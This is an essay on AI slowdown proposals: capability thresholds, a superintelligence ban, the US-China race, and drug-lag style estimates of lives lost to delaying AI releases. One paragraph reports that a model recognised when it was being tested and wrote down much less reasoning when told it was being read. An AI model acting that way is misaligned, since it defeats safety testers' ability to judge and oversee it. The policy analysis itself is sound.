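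Capability thresholds also work better than compute limits when algorithms improve. If a new method produces dangerous abilities with less compute, a capability test can still detect them, whereas the model may fall below a limit set in operations. But an official who wants to block training must predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, or interrupt the run to test it.

The AI Futures Project mainly criticizes the tests. Its researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams. They expect case-by-case approval to produce "safety-washing", in which companies take the same risks with official approval. Lifland thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models because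 he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

Recent tests support their doubts. Safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. When they told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Who must prove what may matter as much as the threshold, because that result would have blocked the release under a law that made developers prove safety, but not under one that made officials prove danger.

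Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, likes many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic's commitment to them. He says the only federal bill the company had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

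### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the strictest of the current proposals, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

The pause would affect developers first. It has no fixed length, so it would last longer if Congress could not agree on regulations, and the overhang would keep growing. The permanent ban has the same measurement problem as Amodei's thresholds. Officials would have to decide which abilities count and recognise when an unfinished system was about to exceed them.

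Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. His argument is persuasive if one believes, as he does, that nobody could control such a system. Unlike Amodei's plan, it does not depend on how good today's safeguards are. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI and could veto the bill.

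### Whether to slow the frontier at all

Some opponents of these plans object to slowing the frontier by any method, most often citing competition with China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

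ChinaTalk replies that Chinese developers depend on American progress not only for models to learn from but also for proven methods to copy and for training data, which they buy more cheaply a few months later. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, so a month of American delay narrows China's gap by less than a month.

American companies also have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, giving up half the compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That estimate would be too optimistic if Chinese spies stole the methods that accumulated during a slowdown,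 or if Chinese companies found ways to use their chips much more efficiently.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would satisfy the people who make this objection, so waiting for a larger one could mean never slowing down. Several people in Washington said they would accept a slower pace once the lead was bigger, but none could say how big.

An agreement with China would avoid the problem. The AI Futures Project advocates that both countries pause for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complains that opponents keep attacking a one-sided pause when supporters have proposed a mutual one. The complaint is fair, but neither government seems keen. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected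 it, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Supporters of a mutual pause disagree about what AI companies should do if there isn't one. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, fears that if careful companies stop alone, the race will continue without them and be more dangerous. The post responds that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

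Another objection is that slower progress delays the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. Amodei wants to slow down, but he feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The usual reply is that people could still use existing models. 80,000 Hours argues that today's AI could transform science and medicine even if nobody built anything more powerful, and Semafor's columnist expects it to produce years of growth once there are enough data centres. This argument is convincing for tasks that current models can do but that few hospitals or laboratories use them for. A research cap might speed up those uses by freeing chips. But the argument doesn't cover patients whose treatment depends on abilities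 that no model has yet.

Some critics worry most about the officials who would enforce the limits. Le Pogam complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave and none to the people who would hold a kill switch over it, according to Freedom Bunker. Some advocates of regulation have had the same worry. In a 2024 report on regulating compute, researchers from OpenAI and several universities warned that companies and other powerful groups might use state control of compute for their own ends, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. They also warned that monitoring chips could expose private data and trade secrets.

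This objection is hard to dismiss because in June 2026 officials withdrew one model and reviewed another's customers without a settled procedure. Amodei proposes defining the procedure in law. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, go further and would avoid creating any regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend first preparing the means to do it.

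The design of a limit also affects how much power officials get. If the limit is a cap on compute or perplexity, officials only have to check a number, and a developer can tell in advance whether it will comply. A safety threshold requires officials to judge each model, which gives them more opportunity to favour one company or punish another. But a cap restricts safe models just as strictly as unsafe ones, and somebody still has to decide where to set it.

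## Estimates of lives lost to delay, from medicines to AI

The first estimates of lives lost to safety rules were about medicines. Doctors and economists multiplied the number of people a drug would save each year by the number of years regulators took to approve it, and some of the totals were very large. Critics of AI regulation have borrowed the argument, usually without calculating a total. Even for medicines, where approval dates are on record and trials have measured what the drugs do, estimates for a single class of drug differ by a factor of about 30.

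### The drug lag

The US Congress tightened drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Until then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 180 days to reject a drug as unsafe. The new law removed the deadline and also required the maker to prove that the drug worked.

By the late 1960s, doctors abroad were using some new drugs months or years before American doctors could. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain and called the delay the "drug lag". *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) gives the example of propranolol, the first beta blocker (a class of heart drugs) sold in the United States. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Britain did.

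*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated what the 1962 law had cost consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model, fitted to the years before the law and based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He concluded that consumers had lost far more from useful drugs that never appeared than they had saved by not buying useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

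Peltzman's article measures money rather than deaths, and it leaves drug safety to a longer study. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent article on research ethics, nevertheless cites Peltzman's article as finding that the law had not measurably improved safety.

Gieringer agrees with Peltzman's conclusion but lists several objections to his method. The fall in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar fall. Drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. A company's income from a drug is a poor measure of the drug's effect on health. Wardell's figures partly weaken the first objection. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971, so something specific to the United States probably contributed.

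### What the beta-blocker delay cost

In November 1981 the FDA approved a beta blocker called timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after the publication of a trial showing that it worked. The agency estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer multiplies that rate by the seven-month delay and gets about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths.

Wardell argued that clinical evidence for beta blockers existed as early as 1974. Counting from then gives a seven-year delay and 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*, Louis Lasagna of Tufts University put the deaths from a seven-year delay at 119,000, which is 17,000 a year. The Daily Signal uses 17,000 a year as an upper limit and estimates up to 100,000 deaths.

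| Estimate | Lives saved a year | Delay counted | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from the timolol trial | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 months | 4,000 to 5,800 |
| Gieringer, from the evidence of 1974 | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 years | 45,000 to 70,000 |
| The Daily Signal | Up to 17,000 | About 6 years (implied) | Up to 100,000 |
| Lasagna | 17,000 (implied) | 7 years | 119,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Counting from 1974 assumes that the FDA should have acted on early evidence, which can turn out to be wrong. The agency was also waiting for long-term animal studies, because some beta blockers had caused cancer in animals. According to Econlib, critics replied that a possible cancer risk could not justify withholding drugs that would save at least 10,000 people a year.

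Patients also had a substitute, propranolol, which had been on sale since 1968. Doctors could legally prescribe it to prevent second heart attacks, although the FDA had not approved that use. Gieringer points out that most doctors are reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Patients whose doctors did so lost little or nothing from the delay, so the pass-through from late approval to deaths was below 1.

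Some estimates also count deaths that the delay didn't cause. The *Cato Handbook for Congress* reports that 25,000 Americans died of kidney cancer during the three and a half years the FDA took to approve the drug interleukin-2. That figure includes everyone who died of the disease, but the drug helps only a minority of patients, so faster approval would have saved far fewer.

### An estimate for all new drugs

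Gieringer also estimated how many lives are lost to delay for new drugs in general. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in the death rate from each of 11 diseases between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. Together, the drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people a year by 1977.

That is 100,000 to 204,000 deaths a year in a population of 200 million, a round figure that reproduces his results. Drugs took 27 years to achieve this reduction, so each year they lowered the annual toll by a further 3,700 to 7,600. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's toll would have been higher by that amount, adding 37,000 to 76,000 deaths over a decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, because its main drugs came before 1950, reduces the lower figure to 32,000.

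The FDA was taking between 8 and 19 months to approve important drugs. The lowest estimate is therefore 32,000 × 8/12, or about 21,000 lives a decade, and the highest is 76,000 × 19/12, or about 120,000.

Gieringer weighs this against the harm that the FDA prevented. Countries with looser rules had roughly one disaster on the scale of thalidomide every two or three decades. He estimates from their experience that American regulation spared about 5,000 people a decade from death or serious injury, and 10,000 at most. Even his lowest estimate of the deaths from delay is twice the higher figure.

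His comparison has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Progress against most of the 11 diseases came from drugs approved before 1962, when approval was quick, and later drugs may have saved more lives or fewer. He also counts the entire approval time as delay, which assumes that a country with no regulator would have used every drug just as widely from the day its maker applied for approval. Regulators abroad took time too, though those in four of the five countries covered by a government study were 6 to 18 months faster.

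Drugs for high blood pressure accounted for many of the lives saved, but doctors made little use of them for more than ten years, until a public education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not necessarily have brought the campaign forward by a year, so Gieringer may overstate the number of lives lost to delay. On the other hand, Gieringer understates the harm by leaving out non-fatal illness, including crippling strokes, and drugs that companies never developed because of the rules.

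### Why nobody counts the dead

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, explains why a regulator might delay too much. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name some of the victims and blame the agency. People also die when it fails to approve a good drug, but "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that faster approval could be worthwhile even if bad drugs killed hundreds more people, provided it saved thousands of other patients.

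Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find that the FDA gives far too much weight to the harm caused by drugs it approves, compared with the harm caused by withholding drugs, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this imbalance worse. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, complained that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals that his staff could not count them.

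In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and set the agency targets for faster decisions on drug approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that the faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimate, as an extreme upper limit, that 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons.

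This is better evidence than most estimates of the drug lag, because it uses real changes in approval times and counts both kinds of harm. But Philipson and colleagues converted an economic gain into life-years rather than observing the life-years in patients. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* puts the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which matches the life-year figures exactly at $100,000 per life-year. That total seems to include drug companies' gains of $11 billion to $13 billion. Consumers alone gained $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate. The low end is slightly below the upper limit for harm. Faster approval therefore probably helped patients, but the margin is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

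The case for faster approval also varies by disease. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2015), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and at 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the FDA's.

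The United States has since stopped lagging, at least behind Germany. In *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany*, Blankart, Naci and Chandra (2022) looked at 599 approvals from 2004 to 2018. Of the new medicines approved in either country, 92% were available in the United States and 80% in Germany, where the median approval came four months later.

### The argument applied to AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of this argument about AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI in any way would lead to deaths, and that letting people die for lack of an AI that someone had prevented from existing was "a form of murder". He did not estimate the number of deaths. His wording suggests that he meant delays to development, since an AI that has finished training already exists, but he did not distinguish between stopping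 a model from being built and releasing it six weeks late.

Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (Cato Institute, 2025) explains more carefully how the harm would happen. In the short run, society loses the money spent on compliance and the work that companies would otherwise have done. In the long run, it loses products that never appear, which might include a life-saving treatment or an early warning of a natural disaster. Levine is most worried about state laws that regulate AI models directly, especially any that require approval each time a company changes a model or uses it for a new task. Such a rule would delay release and adoption, and could stop some projects.

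Levine gives no estimate of lives lost. He relies partly on a comparison with Europe, where the seven largest technology companies are together worth a twentieth as much as the seven largest American ones. That gap has many causes besides regulation. He also wrote that the EU AI Act was already discouraging companies from launching models in Europe, but GovAI later found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any launches.

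#### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides the most detailed numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, though it might also kill everyone.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

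(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, people could expect 60 years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Bostrom then adds to his model the assumption that safety improves during a delay. The best delay is usually short, seldom more than a few years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research advances very quickly, and achieves little if it barely advances. For many of the settings he tried, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

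His model covers a delay to superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so it cannot be used to estimate the deaths caused by holding back an AI model such as Claude Fable 5. Multiplying 170,000 deaths a day by 42 days gives about 7.1 million, but a six-week hold would cause that many deaths only if it delayed superintelligence by six weeks and superintelligence then stopped nearly all deaths at once. Using 7.1 million for an ordinary release delay repeats the mistake in the kidney cancer figure, because it counts everyone who dies rather than those the product would have saved.

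Bostrom also considers only people alive today, so a catastrophe that prevented all future generations would count no more in his model than the deaths of everyone now living. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to quote the paper as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that counting only people alive today is not his all-things-considered view of ethics, but he thinks it could be one part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence might kill him before he turns 65.

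People can expect large medical benefits from AI and still favor delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, yet he wants the industry to slow down.

### How many lives a six-week hold might cost

None of these authors estimates the lives lost to any delay that has actually happened to an AI model. The formula is simple:

lives lost = lives saved per year × years of delay × pass-through

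Suppose a new frontier model would save 100,000 lives a year, and a rule delays its release by 42 days. The 100,000 figure is invented, since nobody has measured how many lives any frontier model saves. With a pass-through of 1, 100,000 × 42/365, or about 11,500, lives are lost to the delay.

Lifland considered Anthropic's delayed pretraining and estimated that a six-week delay at that stage would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later. If medical benefits arrived later by the same amount, the loss would be 550 to 820 lives. But his model is about how fast AI automates AI research, and applying it to medicine is an assumption. A hospital waiting for the delayed AI model could lose the full six weeks, while a drug laboratory that is short of patient data rather than AI could lose no time.

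The annual benefit should include only the lives that the new model would save and existing models would not. If existing models could already save 90,000 of the 100,000 people, the hold would put only 10,000 lives a year at stake.

| Invented case | Lives a year at stake | Days later | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week hold, nobody has a substitute | 100,000 | 42 | 11,500 |
| The same hold, with an equal model from a competitor after three weeks | 100,000 | 21 | 5,800 |
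| The same hold, when older models do most of the work | 10,000 | 42 | 1,150 |
| Pretraining delay, using Lifland's shift | 100,000 | 2 to 3 | 550 to 820 |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the rule delays something by six weeks in every row. The estimates also assume that the annual benefit is known, which for AI is the least certain number. The Italian studies measured programmers' output, share prices and analysts' forecasts, none of which can be converted into a number of lives.

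### Whether slow adoption makes delay less costly

Companies are adopting AI steadily but not quickly. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

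Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is to be expected. They think AI's large economic effects will take decades to arrive, even if the models improve fast, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which includes much of medicine.

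A few weeks' delay in launching a medical tool can matter even if hospitals take years to adopt it. Suppose a diagnostic tool saves no one on the day it launches, but the number of lives it saves each year rises steadily as hospitals adopt it, reaching 100,000 after five years and staying there. If the tool launches six weeks late and each hospital therefore adopts it six weeks later, it saves about 2,300 fewer people a year during the five years of growth. The total is about 11,500, the same as the delay would cause if every hospital adopted the tool on launch day. Slow adoption spreads the deaths over a longer period, which makes them even harder to notice.

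The loss is smaller when the timing of adoption depends on something other than the launch date. If a laboratory uses a new model to design a drug and starts the clinical trial as soon as the design is ready, a six-week delay in releasing the model makes the drug six weeks late, however long the trial lasts. But if the hospitals that would run the trial have no room until October, a design finished in August enters the trial at the same time as one finished in June.

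Organisational change has the same double effect. If a hospital needs a year to train its staff after it gets the model, any delay in release postpones the benefits by the same amount. But if the hospital can't use the model until it finishes replacing its computer system next spring, a delay that ends before then makes no difference. Blood pressure drugs were closer to the second case, because many patients were waiting for doctors to learn about the drugs rather than for the FDA to approve them.

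A replacement can also limit the loss. Suppose a better tool comes out on its original schedule, at a point when the first tool, if not delayed, would be saving only 10,000 lives a year, and hospitals adopt the better tool just as quickly either way. The delay then shortens the first tool's time on the market by six weeks, and the loss is the 1,150 lives it would have saved in its last six weeks. Frontier models often have successors within months, so this may be common.

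The surveys suggest that many organisations have reasons for waiting that are unrelated to the latest model. If access were the main obstacle, profits would probably have risen more as companies expanded their use of AI. But profits are a poor measure of health benefits, and neither survey shows what would have happened if a model had come out six weeks later. To find out, researchers would need to know when hospitals and laboratories planned to start using a model and when they actually did.

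### Repeated delays and products that nobody builds

The calculation so far treats each delay as a single event. Critics of regulation can reasonably reply that a rule that causes one six-week delay will probably cause others.

How the losses add up depends on the kind of delay. If a rule holds back every release by six weeks but development continues as before, users stay six weeks behind rather than falling further behind with each release. The total loss still grows if AI keeps getting more useful. Suppose the number of lives saved per year rises by 100,000 every year. A six-week lag then means about 11,500 fewer lives saved each year for as long as the growth lasts. Gieringer applied the same reasoning to drugs.

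Development delays can accumulate, because developers use each model to help build the next. If ten six-week delays each pushed back all later progress by the full six weeks, the total delay would be 420 days, or about 115,000 lives lost at a rate of 100,000 per year of delay. If each pushed back progress by only two or three days, the total would be 20 to 30 days, or about 5,500 to 8,200 lives.

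The most important reply is that some products may never exist. Drug companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs a year after the 1962 law as before it, and calculations based on days of delay leave out drugs that are never introduced. If a rule stopped a company from building a tool that would have saved 5,000 people a year for ten years, the loss would be 50,000 lives, over four times the loss from the six-week hold.

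Research on cancer drugs suggests that a longer wait for approval or sale can discourage investment. Budish, Roin and Williams studied whether companies neglect treatments that need long trials because patents keep running during the trials. According to Econlib, they valued the life-years lost at $89 billion for each year's patients, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. At the $100,000 per life-year they used, $89 billion is equivalent to 890,000 life-years.

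The evidence that short holds discourage investment in AI is much weaker, though few statistics would record companies that never started. Investors kept funding Anthropic while it withheld Mythos Preview, although the fall in some Italian share prices during the ChatGPT ban might reflect fear of future rules. The risk is probably greatest for small companies with a single medical product, because they cannot wait long for approval and an unclear rule may deter their investors.

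### Harms avoided during the delay

A count of the lives lost to delay is incomplete without the lives that the delay saves, by preventing an attack or an accident or by giving people time to fix a fault. The people saved are as hard to see as those in the invisible graveyard, because nobody can name the patient who would have died in a cyberattack that the delay prevented.

A six-week hold that results in 11,500 deaths saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill 1.15 million people. If the hold results in only 550 to 820 deaths, the same reduction is enough for a disaster that would kill 55,000 to 82,000.

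The same test applies to Bostrom's much larger numbers. Even if a six-week delay really did lead to 7.1 million deaths, about 0.09% of the world's 8.2 billion people, it would save more people than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on how developers used the time. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing AI down needs a plan for those scenarios, and that opposing all restraint amounts to planning to die.

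Pass-through applies to harms as well as benefits. If criminals get an equally capable model from a competitor after two weeks, a six-week hold protects people for two weeks at most. If the hold only delays the same attack by six weeks, it saves far fewer lives than preventing the attack would. The hold on Mythos Preview had a more lasting benefit where software makers used the time to fix flaws permanently. Assuming a pass-through of 1 for medical benefits and close to zero for attacks, or the reverse, determines in advance whether a delay appears to cost lives or save them.

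The history of thalidomide also raises doubts about whether waiting alone reveals dangers. The FDA had already postponed its decision on the drug when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. Later, 13 of 22 animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. Gieringer therefore thinks the FDA might well have eventually approved thalidomide if other countries had been equally cautious. Americans were safe because people elsewhere had taken the drug first and doctors had noticed the birth defects. A limited release of an AI model might provide some of that experience, whereas delaying release without testing the model could leave its dangers unknown.

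Gieringer proposed letting people buy unapproved drugs with a clear warning, so that patients could decide which risks to take. This is attractive for medicines because the patient bears most of the risk. He accepts that antibiotics may be an exception, since one person's overuse can breed resistant bacteria that infect others. Many of the AI risks behind the holds of 2026 also fall on people other than the user. If someone uses a model to disable a hospital's computers, a warning label on the model does not protect the patients.
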